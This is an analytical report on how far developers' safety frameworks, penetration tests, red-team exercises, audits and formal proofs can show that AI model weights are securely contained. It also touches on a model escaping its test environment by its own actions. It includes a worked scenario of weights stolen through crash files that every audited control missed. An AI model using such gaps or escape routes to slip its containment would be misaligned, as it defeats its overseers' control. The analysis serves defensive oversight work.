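Outside assessors also need the freedom to report what they find, and all twelve developers scored 0% for this. None commits in its framework to letting the people who assess its models or safeguards write their reports independently. If testers found a way to steal the weights, the developer could edit their report before anyone else saw it without breaking its framework. There is no evidence that any developer has done this, but readers can't fully rely on a favourable report if the company had the right to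 change it.

### Newer frameworks and system cards

The study scored older texts, such as version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, so its results don't show how the rules now in force would do on the same criterion.

Anthropic's current policy describes the kind of argument a developer should make about its safeguards, and in some situations Anthropic must delay its work until it has a strong one. This is a process for soliciting proof, so it would earn partial credit. To score above 50%, Anthropic would have to state in advance its argument for meeting a security threshold it has committed to, with evidence and confidence levels. The clearest security level in the policy, roughly SL4, wouldn't count as such a threshold because Anthropic only recommends it to the industry.

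OpenAI would also earn partial credit for evaluating whether its combined protections are sufficient, a process it describes in *Managing frontier AI risk*. But it has not given the evidence from that evaluation or stated how confident it is in the answer. Even if the evaluation found the protections insufficient, OpenAI's leaders could still accept the risk. The framework that SaferAI graded made them responsible for all final decisions, "including accepting residual risks", but accepting a risk doesn't show that it is small.

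Developers also publish system cards (or model cards), which describe a particular model and usually come out with it. Stelling and colleagues deliberately excluded these because a framework is a standing commitment while a card describes a single moment, because big companies publish far more than small ones, and because cards vary in depth even within one company. These are good reasons in a study of what companies have committed to. But a system card might well contain evidence about a developer's actual security, and that evidence would be as relevant to whether containment is sufficient as the same evidence in a framework.

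A system card normally comes out when the model is released. Anthropic published its report on activating ASL-3 in the same month that it released the first model to need those protections. Even strong evidence in these documents therefore reaches outsiders after the model has become worth stealing. The same limit applies to the Risk Reports that Anthropic now publishes, unless they assess the security of models it hasn't yet trained.

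A reader can still check a system card or a Risk Report against the criterion. A list of controls is evidence only that they exist, and a report that testers failed to get past them is evidence that they work against attackers like the testers. The document comes close to proof of sufficiency only if it also includes the security threshold, an argument that the tests cover the ways an attacker could get in, and a confidence level. Some companies have released models without a system card. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI did this with Grok 4, although it had committed to sharing the results of its evaluations.

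### Letter grades for whole companies

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) covers more than frameworks. It grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains. Seven experts read public documents, including model cards, and the companies' survey answers. They gave each company a letter grade in each domain, using weights they chose themselves, and the institute averaged the results. Anthropic came first with a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, as Axios reported in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

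The experts saw evidence that SaferAI had excluded, but they made much the same criticism. They found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published fuller frameworks, but that these "sometimes lack quantitative thresholds, genuinely independent audits, and clear decision authority". The Future of Life Institute advised Anthropic to replace its qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones tied to risk, and advised OpenAI to end its leadership's power to override the company's Safety Advisory Group. It advised Google DeepMind to set up independent audits, and said it was unclear which body at the company could halt a deployment without the executives' agreement.

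The institute told each of the other four companies, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral, to publish a full safety framework. Without a framework, they have no published security threshold that would need proof.

The letter grades can't show whether any company's containment works, because they average over very different things. Anthropic led in five of the six domains, with a B+ for information sharing and a B for governance. According to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index*, a strong score for disclosure or governance doesn't show how a model will resist attacks. The companies scored lowest on existential safety, which covers efforts to avoid losing control of very capable AI but, as eWeek points out, not conventional cybersecurity controls.

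A good grade guarantees little. The index used evidence collected up to 3 June 2026, and in July OpenAI and Anthropic, which have two of the three highest grades, both disclosed that their models had been involved in hacking incidents. This doesn't show that they are less secure than the companies below them, because the index rewards openness, and open companies are more likely to report their failures. Freedman and Hadfield (2026), writing in *Fortune*, argue that the public learned of these incidents only because the companies chose to disclose them. A company that kept a similar incident quiet would not have had its grade lowered for it in the next index.

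Graders also disagree about which company is ahead. SaferAI puts Meta (21%) just above Google DeepMind (20%), while AI Lab Watch, another scorecard, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Stelling and colleagues explain that they score explicit commitments, and that Meta's text is stronger on modelling risks and on monitoring after release. They say the other graders also count things like published safety research. That explanation seems right, so a company's rank depends a lot on what the grader counts.

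Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung's *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024), which predates both of these rankings, proposed grading frameworks from A to F on seven criteria, with 21 indicators to make the criteria more concrete. Stelling and colleagues object that broad criteria like "robustness" leave open which practices would satisfy them. This is a serious problem for containment, because a grader could give a framework a B for robustness without noticing that nobody had tried to prove its containment measures sufficient.

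### Do developers need to prove it in advance?

The critics' case can be put as a short argument:

1. Outsiders should believe that a developer's containment is sufficient only if they have evidence for it.
2. The evidence has to exist before the model becomes dangerous, because nobody can undo a theft and dangerous capabilities can arrive sooner than expected.
3. The frameworks don't contain this evidence, and outside verification is too weak to replace it.
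4. So outsiders don't have good reason to believe that containment is sufficient.

Stelling and colleagues similarly conclude that outsiders have "limited basis for assessing whether current practices are adequate". This is a weaker claim than saying that containment is insufficient, and several replies to the critics work only against the stronger claim.

The study scores what companies write down, which may differ from what they do. It acknowledges that its scores may underrate a company with strong security and a thin framework, and overrate one that makes detailed promises and breaks them. It adds that outsiders cannot tell these companies apart without independent audits.

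xAI's 0% doesn't measure its security, because the company may have security measures it hasn't published. But outsiders can't rely on measures they know nothing about. The company's silence is weak evidence either way, because a company with good results would want to publish them but would also have reasons to keep the details from attackers.

Frontier AI safety is a young field. Aviation and nuclear power had decades to learn how to manage their risks, and Stelling and colleagues, who call their own criteria aspirational, suggest that low scores may be natural at this stage. The field's youth is a good reason not to blame developers too much for the missing proof, but it is also a reason to expect that some containment measures will turn out not to work.

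Developers can't fix their measures in advance because attackers change their methods, and a detailed plan made today may leave a developer stuck with the wrong defences in a year. Google DeepMind describes tailoring its mitigations in an "iterative and flexible" way, and Anthropic has complained that lists of controls are too rigid.

This reply is correct about lists of controls. It also counts against part of SaferAI's criterion, under which the link between a capability threshold and its security threshold should leave as little as possible to discretion. A developer that discovers a new kind of attack needs discretion to respond to it.

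But the developer can still commit in advance to a standard of proof. It can name the attacker, the chance of success it will tolerate, the kinds of test it will run, and the result that would make it stop. If the threat changes, it can swap one control for another and run the tests again. Suppose a developer commits to SL3 and plans to rely on a particular brand of security key. If someone breaks that brand, the developer should buy different keys, but what it has to prove stays the same. The need for flexible measures therefore doesn't show that the standard of proof must be flexible too.

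A developer can't be sure when a model will cross a capability threshold, and evidence about security gets old. Tests from a year ago might not show much about security against today's attackers. This version of the reply is harder to answer, but it supports testing early and often, with a safety margin, which is roughly what the critics want. It would be a problem for them only if they thought a single proof could last forever.

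**Developers should answer only for the risk that they add.** If several other companies already have equally dangerous models with poor security, one more badly protected model may add little risk. Developers have written versions of this idea into their frameworks. In version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic wrote that it might lower its required safeguards if a competitor had similarly dangerous models without equivalent protection, since "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". In that case, it would also have had to acknowledge the overall risk publicly and press the US government to regulate. Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework allows the company to justify deployment decisions by comparing the risk it adds with what its competitors do. Meta's threshold applies only to a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe.

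Suppose that six companies have equally dangerous models, that each model has a 20% chance of being stolen in a given year, and that the thefts are independent. The chance that at least one is stolen is 1 − 0.8^6, or about 74%. If one company spends heavily to cut its own chance to 5%, the total falls only to about 69%, and the company could reasonably ask whether five points are worth the money and the delay. But all six companies can reason this way. If they all decide against the spending, the total stays at about 74%, almost three times the 26% or so it would be if they all cut their chance to 5%.

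Stelling and colleagues also worry that if developers measure themselves against one another, a company that lowers its standards will lower them for everyone. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally, some of them citing what competitors do. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has pointed out that fixed thresholds could put a careful company at a disadvantage if its competitors continue with weaker safeguards. Both concerns are valid. A careful company would have to pay for strong security by itself, while the benefit depends mostly on what the others do, so this looks like a problem that companies would have to solve together.

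The appeal to added risk mostly fails as proof, though. It gives a developer a reason to continue with containment that falls short of the threshold, but it doesn't show that the containment meets the threshold. To know that it adds little risk, the developer also needs evidence of how likely its own model is to be stolen and how well its competitors protect theirs, and the second is even harder to get.

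The reply does succeed in one case, when someone has already openly released an equally capable model. A thief then gains very little by stealing another, so the developer doesn't need to prove much about the security of its weights. This will rarely apply to a company's newest model, which is valuable to thieves because nothing as good is freely available. The reply also fails for a model that breaks out of its test environment and into somebody else's computers, since their owners are harmed however many similar models exist.

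## What penetration tests and red-team exercises can establish

Google DeepMind mentions testing in its framework as evidence for its security, and OpenAI has had red teams attack its containment. If a tester copies the weights, the developer's containment is insufficient, whatever the developer claims in its framework. The developer learns much less if the tester fails.

### A penetration test from start to finish

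An AI developer might hire three people for two weeks to attack the computers that store its model weights. The *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment*, from the American standards institute NIST, divides such a test into planning, discovery, attack and reporting.

During planning, the developer and the testers agree on the scope and the rules. The scope might include the storage cluster and the login system but leave out employees' home computers. The rules might forbid certain tools, limit the work to certain hours, and require the testers to stop before any step that would cause damage. The testers can play an outsider who knows only some internet addresses, or an insider with an ordinary employee's account.

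In the discovery phase, testers map the machines they can reach, collect staff names, and compare the software they find with databases of known flaws. Then they attack. A successful attack often gives them only slightly more access, so they repeat the discovery from their new position and attack again. They might find an old password in a shared folder, use it to log in to a backup server, and discover that this server can read the weights. None of these weaknesses alone would be enough to reach the weights. According to NIST, most penetration tests look for such combinations, which is an advantage over checking a list of controls one by one.

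In their report, the testers describe each weakness, rate its risk and suggest a repair. After the developer has made the repairs, the testers should repeat the attacks that worked. This retest shows only whether those attacks still work. For example, it can confirm that an exposed password no longer works, but not that nobody has left another password in another folder.

In a red-team exercise, the testers are given a goal, such as copying the weights, and may take almost any route to it, including tricking staff or walking into the building. The defenders usually don't know about the exercise, so it also tests whether they notice an attack and respond in time.

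A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders who report flaws. It can attract people with more varied skills than any single team has. But a lack of reports doesn't show that the developer's defences are good, because nobody knows how many people tried to reach the model weights or how hard they tried. Someone who found a way in might also earn more by selling it to a thief than by reporting it.

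A test can prove that a weakness exists by finding one, but a clean report from the three testers shows only that they found none with their skills, in two weeks, under those rules.

### What a run of failed attacks is worth

Suppose that each attack has the same chance p of succeeding, and that the attacks are independent. The chance that n attacks in a row all fail is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which such a run would happen only 5% of the time:

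p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For large n this is about 3/n. It is the same calculation that requires 59 failed attacks to support a limit of 5%.

The table shows what this bound means for a developer that faces 20 real attacks a year, each as strong as the tests.

| Failed test attacks in a row | Upper bound on the chance per attack | Chance of at least one success in 20 real attacks, at that bound |
|---|---|---|
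| 10 | 26% | Over 99% |
| 59 | 5% | 64% |
| 299 | 1% | 18% |
| About 5,960 | 0.05% | 1% |

A system that one attack in four gets through could still pass ten tests in a row, a result that would look impressive in a system card. One in four is an upper bound on the chance that an attack succeeds, so the true chance might be far lower, but the developer wouldn't know that from its tests.

Showing that the yearly chance of a breach is at most 1% would take about 5,960 test attacks, all of them unsuccessful. At $1 million per attack, the top of RAND's range for SL3, these tests would cost about $6 billion.

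### Where the arithmetic is too generous

The formula holds only if the attacks are independent, but testers share training, tools and habits. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) describes a similar problem in safety engineering. Separate teams wrote versions of the same program, hoping that one would work where another failed. This helped, but much less than it would have if the versions had failed independently, partly because some inputs are difficult for everyone. Similarly, if one experienced tester overlooks a security hole, the next is probably more likely to miss it too. If there is a 10% chance that the system has a hole that all available testers would miss, a thousand clean tests by those testers will not lower that chance.

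The tests also have to resemble the real attacks. Three testers working for two weeks put in six person-weeks, while RAND's SL3 attacker is a group of ten professionals working for several months. If "several" means four, the group puts in about 170 person-weeks, so the test used less than 4% of the effort the developer claims to withstand.

Real attackers also choose where to attack. Suppose a building has a hundred doors and one is unlocked. A tester who tries one door at random has a 1% chance of getting in, and fifty such testers would more likely than not all fail. A burglar who watches the building for a week will go to the unlocked door. An attacker can also wait for someone to discover a new flaw in software the developer uses, whereas a test ends on a fixed date.

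A developer's systems change after they are tested. NIST calls an assessment a "snapshot" of security and suggests that, because of the cost and risk, a penetration test once a year may be enough. That is reasonable for an ordinary company, but if an AI developer tests its systems in March and builds a new cluster in June, the test doesn't cover the new cluster.

The rules exclude some attacks, such as bribing an employee or threatening her family, even though SL3 is supposed to cover insiders. Testers usually get an employee's login instead. This shows how much damage a bribed employee could do, but not how likely an employee is to take a bribe.

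Other differences give testers an advantage over a real thief. Testers often receive documents or logins that a thief would have to steal first, so if they still fail, the result is stronger evidence of security than the count alone. But a developer can't assume that the two kinds of difference cancel out.

### Learning from a system that hasn't failed yet

Littlewood and Strigini were mainly interested in software that must almost never fail, such as the controls of an airliner. They asked how much anyone can learn by watching such software run perfectly. For an observer who starts with no other knowledge, the chance that a program which has run for a time t₀ without failing will last for a further time t is

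t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has even odds of running another 1,000 without failing. To establish even odds that it will last a billion hours, someone would have to watch it run without failing for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years.

The formula assumes that failures arrive at a constant average rate, and break-ins may do so too. The *Conference Report* on COMPASS '96, a meeting about computer assurance, describes a Swedish experiment in which students tried to break into a system. Their successes seemed to follow this pattern, with an average of four hours per break-in. Professional attackers may differ from students, but if the pattern holds for them, a red team that has failed for twelve weeks would still have an even chance of succeeding in the next twelve. To be 99% sure of surviving one more year of constant attack, a developer would need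 99 years of such attack without a break-in.

A developer that fixes a vulnerability can't simply combine the clean tests from before and after the repair, because the repair can introduce a new fault. Littlewood and Strigini see no way to gain confidence in a repair except to run the repaired system for a long time without a failure.

Testing also brings diminishing returns. In data from one command and control system, multiplying the running time by almost twelve lengthened the average time to the next failure less than fourfold. The common faults had appeared early, and the remaining ones rarely caused failures.

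AI developers don't need anything like one failure in a billion hours, but even the fairly modest goal of a 1% yearly risk requires the 99 years above.

A better reply is that a developer has evidence about its system besides test results, such as who designed it, how, and how well their earlier systems held up. Littlewood and Strigini accept that such evidence counts, but they calculate that it adds less than people hope. If a method has worked on all n earlier projects, an observer who started with no opinion should expect it to work on the next one with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). After five successes, that is 86%. A long test without failures then helps, but not dramatically. Anyone who wants to be very confident after a short test needs good reasons to be very confident before it.

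Computers have also become much cheaper since 1993. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, agree that engineers can now simulate very long tests, but point out that confidence in those tests then depends on whether the simulation is accurate and the program that judges the results is correct.

This matters most for a model that escapes by its own actions. An attempt by an AI agent costs far less than an attempt by ten professionals, so a developer might well afford 5,960 of them. But if one model makes all the attempts, they will all miss the weaknesses that model can't find, and the next model may find them. The test environment also has to match the real one, including any misconfigurations.

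Some engineers whom Littlewood and Strigini respect want to stop using probabilities for design faults, because they think people easily fool themselves with such numbers. Others have used the 1993 paper to argue that, since nobody can demonstrate such high reliability, it is right to certify software for following good practice. An AI developer could make the same argument for its list of controls.

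Littlewood and Strigini reject this. They think one benefit of using probabilities is discovering how few grounds for confidence there are. They also deny having set a fixed numerical limit on what tests can show, since the limit depends on the system and the evidence. The international safety standard IEC 61508 takes a middle position. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the standard highly recommends probabilistic testing for the most critical software but acknowledges that such tests can hardly demonstrate extreme reliability.

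### Can anything count against a security claim?

Herley (2016) makes a more basic objection in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*. A break-in shows that a system is insecure, but no observation can show that a system is secure, because a break-in might still happen later. Herley concludes that nobody can refute the claim that some measure is necessary for security, because that would require identifying a secure system that lacks the measure.

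As a result, security advice tends to accumulate. New attacks give people reasons to add measures, but no observation gives them a reason to remove one. Herley's example is the advice to use a different strong password for every account. Someone with 100 accounts would have to memorise 4,525 random bits, about as hard as learning the first 1,362 digits of pi. Similarly, no evidence could disprove a claim that SL3 requires all 262 of RAND's controls.

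The claim that matters for containment is that the measures are sufficient, and a single successful attack can refute it. Testing is therefore still useful under Herley's argument, mainly because an attack might succeed and show that the measures are insufficient.

Herley assumes that people recognise a bad outcome when it happens, which may not hold for model weights. Someone whose bank account has been emptied will notice, but a thief who copies weights leaves the original in place, so the developer may never find out. Years without a known theft are therefore weak evidence that no theft has happened. A red team is better in this respect because it tells the developer when it has got in.

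A claim also has to be specific enough that evidence could prove it wrong. Herley gives "a sufficiently motivated attacker" as an example of a condition so vague that nobody can show it has been met. Similarly, a developer that promises to stop "most" attackers can say after any theft that the thief was an exception. In an IEEE interview, *Cormac Herley Rethinks How We Measure Cybercrime's Impact and Cybersecurity's Effectiveness* (2017), he recommends describing in advance what evidence would convince you that you were wrong.

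Herley's argument is weaker against claims about probability. Frameworks don't need to show that theft is impossible, only that it is unlikely enough, and every clean test slightly lowers the upper bound on its probability. Herley himself finds probabilities useful when the assumed attackers have realistic limits. But claims about probability are harder to refute. If a developer says the yearly chance of theft is below 5% and a theft happens, the developer can blame bad luck. This is another reason to commit in advance to a result that would count as failure, such as at least one of five red teams copying the weights.

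*Guarantees in Security* (2024) proposes that security claims should improve through counterexamples, as scientific theories do. The developer makes a claim, somebody breaks the system in a way the claim didn't account for, and the developer makes a better claim. This seems right for most software, where a company can survive a few counterexamples. But nobody can undo a theft of model weights, so testers have to provide the counterexamples in that case.

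### What nuclear plants and banks do differently

American nuclear plants must have defenses against a hypothetical attack, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission defines in its "design basis threat." The definition covers the attackers' numbers, weapons and skills, and any help they may have from an insider. At least once every three years, a mock attack force with laser-equipped weapons tries to reach equipment whose loss could damage the reactor.

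The regulator decides in advance how strong the attackers should be, so a plant that loses such an exercise can't say that they were stronger than any it had promised to stop. The exercise is imperfect because nobody really shoots, the guards know roughly when to expect it, and a plant tested once every three years would need 30 years to collect ten clean results. But when a plant succeeds, everybody knows how strong an attack it was tested against.

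The European Central Bank's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025) sets detailed rules for realistic test attacks on banks. An outside intelligence firm first studies who might attack a particular bank and how, and looks for useful material such as leaked passwords. The bank then chooses at least three scenarios and sets "flags", targets that the testers must try to capture. The red team attacks the bank's live systems for at least twelve weeks. Only a small control team inside the bank knows about the test, and the most significant banks can't use their own staff as testers.

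An EU law, DORA, has required selected financial firms to carry out such tests since January 2025 (ECB, 2025). Significant institutions must do so at least every three years, according to A&O Shearman's *ECB publishes TIBER-EU SSM implementation guide under DORA* (2025).

TIBER-EU is particularly good at testing inner layers of defence. If the red team gets stuck, the control team can give it a "leg-up", such as access to the internal network, because a real attacker with more time and fewer scruples might have got that far. The control team must record any leg-up and shouldn't hand over a flag or switch off a security control.

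Herley points out that people on a ship with lifeboats have the same experience as people on a ship without them unless the ship sinks, so a backup measure can look useless for years. Giving testers a leg-up past the outer defence is a way to check whether the next one works without waiting for a real breach. An AI developer could give testers a login to its research network and see whether they reach the weights. If they did, the developer would know that the security of the weights depended entirely on keeping thieves out of that network.

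The rules also limit what a test can show. Testers may not bribe, threaten or blackmail employees, and the test has no pass or fail result. An official from the supervising authority follows the test and signs an attestation that the bank carried it out properly, but can refuse if, for example, the test was no longer secret. A bank could presumably lose every flag and still receive its attestation. That suits an exercise meant to help banks learn, but a developer that copied it to prove its containment measures sufficient would need to define what counts as failure.

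Planted weaknesses can help estimate how many real ones the testers missed. Suppose a few trusted employees secretly plant 20 weaknesses in a copy of the system, and the testers find 15 of them, along with 30 real ones. If the real weaknesses are about as hard to find as the planted ones, the testers have found about three quarters of the real ones, so there were about 40 and about 10 remain. If the testers find only 5 of the 20 planted weaknesses and no real ones, their results are weak evidence that the system has no real weaknesses.

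Two teams can make a similar estimate without planting weaknesses. If one finds 20 weaknesses, the other finds 15, and 10 are on both lists, the estimated total is 20 × 15 / 10 = 30. Together the teams found 25, so about five remain. But if the teams think alike, their lists will overlap too much and the estimate will be too low. Planting weaknesses has a similar problem, because people plant the kinds they already know about. Both methods are better at showing that a test missed many weaknesses than at confirming that it found most of them.

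### What a developer would have to publish

For a clean test to count as evidence that containment is sufficient, readers need to know which attackers the testers imitated, how many people worked and for how long, where they started, what the rules excluded, and which systems they attacked on which dates. They also need to know how many separate attempts there were, what help the testers were given, how far each attempt got, and whether the defenders noticed. The developer should also say what it has repaired or changed since the test, and whether anyone has tested those changes.

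The developer should also announce each test before it starts, along with the result that would count as failure. Otherwise it can keep testing until it gets a result it likes. If a system is weak enough that each test has a 50% chance of breaking it, there is a 97% chance that at least one of five tests will not break it, and the developer could publish only that test.

A useful summary might read: "Three outside teams, each with ten people, spent four months trying to copy the weights, starting from an ordinary employee's account. None succeeded, but two reached the network where the weights are stored, and the defenders noticed only one of them. In a separate trial on a copy of the system, the teams found 14 of 20 planted weaknesses."

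Readers could see from this how weak the statistics are, since three failed attacks leave an upper bound of 63% on the chance that the next one succeeds. They would also have good reason to ask why the defenders missed a team that had reached the storage network.

Publishing test results could help attackers, so developers have good reason to withhold the route a team took, at least until they have closed it, and to show it only to an outside assessor. They have much less reason to withhold the number of attempts, the effort behind them or the rules of the test. An attacker gains little from learning that ten people tried for four months and failed, but outsiders need that information to judge how strongly the failure suggests that the system is secure.

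## What internal reviews, audits and formal verification add

Few developers could afford thousands of test attacks, but they can offer evidence from internal security reviews, accounting firms' audits of their controls, and mathematical proofs that some of their software behaves as specified. Each kind of evidence supports some of the four claims about containment measures (that they exist, cover everything they should, work, and are enough) better than others.

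### Internal review and sign-off

In a typical security review, the engineers who built a system explain it to a separate security team. The reviewers list ways to attack it, compare its safeguards with the company's requirements, and read code or run tests where they have doubts. The project is then on hold until the engineers fix the problems or somebody senior accepts the risk. At Amazon, every software and AI project must pass a review by a central security team.

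Before release, executives or a safety committee consider the results as a whole. If an Amazon model crosses a capability threshold, the team that evaluated it must tell the senior vice president in charge of developing it, the chief security officer and the company's lawyers. Senior leaders then review the planned safeguards, including "how we measure and have assurance about those mitigations", and later decide whether to release the model.

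Internal reviewers can see more than anyone else. They can read the code, look up who has access to the weights, and learn how the last red team got in, so they are well placed to check that measures exist and cover every system. A committee can also ask directly whether the measures are enough.

Outsiders usually learn only that the committee approved, and the value of that approval as evidence depends on how often the committee approves inadequate systems. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that a developer's containment is adequate, and the committee approves 95% of adequate systems. If it also approves 80% of inadequate ones, its approval should raise the reader's confidence only to 54% (0.95 / (0.95 + 0.80) ≈ 0.54). If it approves only 20% of inadequate ones, the reader's confidence should rise to 83%.

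Criteria fixed beforehand make it harder to approve an inadequate system. If a committee wrote in January that it would refuse any model whose weights a red team had copied, it can't easily decide in June that the copying didn't matter. The committee also needs the power to refuse, and outsiders need to know whether it has ever used it. Dissent should be recorded because approval alone doesn't show whether the vote was 4–3 or unanimous. The dissenters may also have named the attack path that worries them, which would help an outside assessor decide where to look.

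The obvious weakness of internal review is that the reviewers' employer wants to release the model, which can affect even honest reviewers. A reviewer who isn't sure that a flaw is serious knows that a delay will annoy her colleagues and that the theft it might prevent will probably never happen. At Amazon, the vice president who receives the evaluation report also runs the team that built the model. That person needs the report to get the problem fixed, but it would be reassuring to know that the chief security officer could block the release alone, since Amazon's framework gives the decision to "senior leadership".

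Most frameworks make it hard to judge how independent the reviewers are. Stelling and colleagues gave seven of the twelve developers 0% for involving internal auditors, who check other departments' work and normally report to the board. Only Anthropic documented a role like a chief risk officer's, and the researchers found it unclear who could veto a decision. Readers therefore can't tell whether a committee's approval is closer to the 54% case or the 83% case.

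### What an auditor checks

In a SOC 2 report, an independent accounting firm examines a company's controls against criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. A Type I report covers the design of the controls on a single date. A Type II report also covers whether the controls worked as designed throughout a period. According to arc42's *SOC 2*, that period is at least three months and typically six to twelve.

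METR's *System and Organization Controls Report (SOC 2® Type 1)* (2025) is a good example of the first type. It covers the platform METR uses to evaluate AI models, including unreleased ones. The auditor concluded that the controls were suitably designed on 1 August 2025 "if its controls operated effectively" on that date, but gave no opinion on whether they did. The examination did not cover Amazon's cloud service, which hosts the platform, and METR's description of the system omits the sandboxes that its developers use. The auditor signed the report in mid-December, four and a half months after the date it covers.

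None of this is unusual or improper, but such a report is not evidence that the controls work. A Type II report is much better evidence. In the Cloud Security Alliance's *Illustrative Type 2 SOC 2® Report* (2023), an auditor judges the company's description of its system, the design of its controls and their operation. According to the accounting firm KPMG, a SOC 2 report also highlights deviations from how the controls should work.

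Type II reports cover periods of very different lengths. The report for ATPI (2025), a travel company, covers December 2024 to February 2025, while the one for ANS (2025), which sells managed IT services, covers a full year. A customer who checks only for the words "Type II" would miss that ANS's auditor examined a period four times as long.

Auditors also rarely check every event. If a company requires a second person to approve each request for access to the weights, the auditor might pick 25 of the year's 400 requests and look for the second approval. Even if 8 of the 400 lacked one, there is a 59% chance that the sample would include none of those 8. If all 25 were approved, the auditor could be 95% confident only that no more than about 11% of the year's requests lacked approval. That may be good enough for expense claims, but a single unapproved request may be enough for someone to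 steal the weights.

The 400 requests come from the company's own records. If an employee copied the weights by a route that creates no request, no sample of requests, however large, could reveal it. An approver who approves every request within two seconds may also pass the audit, because the control requires only that each request be approved.

ISO/IEC 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. A company identifies its risks, decides how to treat them, and explains which of the standard's 93 reference controls it uses and why it leaves out the rest. An outside body audits the documents and then the practice. Its certificate normally lasts three years, with smaller audits in between. The certificate is evidence that the company has a working process for handling the risks it has identified. But each company decides how much risk to accept, so two certified companies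 can have very different security.

### Every control passes and the weights are gone

A hypothetical developer encrypts its stored weights, requires two people to approve each download, logs every download, and closes departing employees' accounts within a day. An auditor tests these controls for a year and finds no deviations.

When a program crashes on the developer's research cluster, a debugging tool saves the contents of the computer's memory to help engineers find the fault. That memory includes the unencrypted weights of any running model, so the crash files contain pieces of the model. The tool puts these files in a shared folder that 600 people can read, including a contractor who maintains the cluster's dashboards. A thief tricks the contractor into revealing her password, copies crash files for two months, and ends up with the complete weights.

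Nobody downloaded the weights from storage, so the two-person rule never applied. The encryption worked, the download log is complete, and the contractor was still employed. The auditor's findings are still true, and they supported the claims that these controls existed, worked, and had been installed on the systems in scope. But the controls were not enough, because none covered crash files.

SOC 2 includes a limited judgement about sufficiency. The auditor decides whether the controls' design gives "reasonable assurance" that the company will meet its commitments, but the company chooses those commitments and identifies the risks to them. METR's commitments include encryption, intrusion detection and regular penetration tests, but none of those it lists specifies an attacker the system must withstand. A developer could commit to stopping the criminal groups in RAND's SL3 and ask for an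 opinion on that. That opinion would be far more useful, but many accounting firms might refuse to sign it because they would have to judge what those groups can do.

An audit report is also only as reliable as the auditor's work. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) reports that in March 2026 an anonymous whistleblower accused Delve, a start-up that automates compliance, of fabricating SOC 2 and ISO 27001 evidence and sending customers to audit firms that rubber-stamped reports. Delve called the accusations misleading and partly inaccurate, The American Bazaar reported. Mondaq's *The Delve Scandal* advises readers of a SOC 2 report to ask what it covers, when the testing took place, what has changed since, and how independent the auditor was. That advice seems sound whether or not the accusations are true.

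### What the seL4 proofs establish

A test covers some of the situations a program might face, while formal verification proves that a stated property holds in every situation that a mathematical model of the program allows. Unlike the result of a red-team exercise, this proof doesn't depend on the attacker's skill, because if no sequence of inputs can break the property, neither a state agency nor a future AI model can find one.

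The best-known example is seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that controls which programs can use which parts of a computer. seL4's developers have proved that its C code does exactly what its specification describes and, for some processors, that the machine code does too. They have also proved that the specification prevents one program from changing another's data without authorisation, obtaining its confidential information, or interfering with its access to resources. Not every proof is available for every processor, but the confidentiality proof now covers 64-bit Arm processors, according to *seL4 security proofs now complete on AArch64*.

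seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the conditions. The hardware must behave as the formal model predicts, and nobody may have tampered with it. About 340 lines of low-level assembly code on Arm have to be correct, as do about 1,200 lines that start the system. Devices that can write to memory without going through the processor must be absent or well behaved. The confidentiality proof also leaves out timing channels, in which a program works out a secret from how long something takes.

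The proof also assumes that people configure the system correctly. If an administrator gives two programs write access to each other's memory, the proof does not guarantee that they are isolated. Confidentiality holds only between separately scheduled groups of programs, called domains, so someone has to assign programs to domains correctly. seL4's developers say that proofs show "exactly what you have stated, not necessarily what you mean". Verified tools can help set up a system as its designer described, but the description may be wrong.

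Nobody has found a functional correctness defect in the roughly 10,000 lines of verified code in the more than 15 years since the developers finished the first proof in 2009. Over the same period, the developers found small defects in every class of unverified code in the kernel, including the start-up code. The proofs assume that this unverified code is correct, so their assumptions are the first place to look for a flaw in a verified system. Further proofs can remove some assumptions. The original article, *seL4*, had to assume a correct compiler (the program that turns C into machine code), but machine-code proofs have made that assumption unnecessary on some processors.

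### Amazon's verified isolation and access rules

SaferAI gave Amazon half marks for proof, partly because Amazon uses formal methods. One of Amazon's newest proofs concerns cloud computers. A hypervisor divides one physical computer into several virtual machines so that different customers can share it. Saidi's *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* describes a small component of Amazon's hypervisor that controls all access to customers' data, including access by the rest of the hypervisor. The engine enforces isolation, but other software decides which virtual machines to create and what resources each one gets.

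The confidentiality proof uses a property called noninterference. If two states s and t look the same to an observer, they must still look the same after the system takes a step:

s ≈ t ⇒ step(s) ≈ step(t)

Amazon Science's *EC2’s formally verified “isolation engine” provides mathematical assurance of virtual-machine isolation* illustrates isolation with two machines that look alike from outside but hold different private values. If a program changes a public value depending on the private one, an observer can tell the machines apart and so learns something about the private value. The proof rules out such steps, except where the system is allowed to release information. Amazon's engineers also proved that operations on one virtual machine do not affect another's private data.

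Mulligan (2025) announced in *Nitro Isolation Engine* that the engine behaves as specified "for all operations" if the modelling assumptions are accurate. Chong, Dockins and colleagues (2026) used the same phrase but added that the proof so far covers the core operations for managing virtual machines, power management and part of fault handling. It doesn't yet cover the management of PCI devices (hardware attached to the computer) or the virtual interrupt controller. The proof also assumes that the hardware and the compiler are correct.

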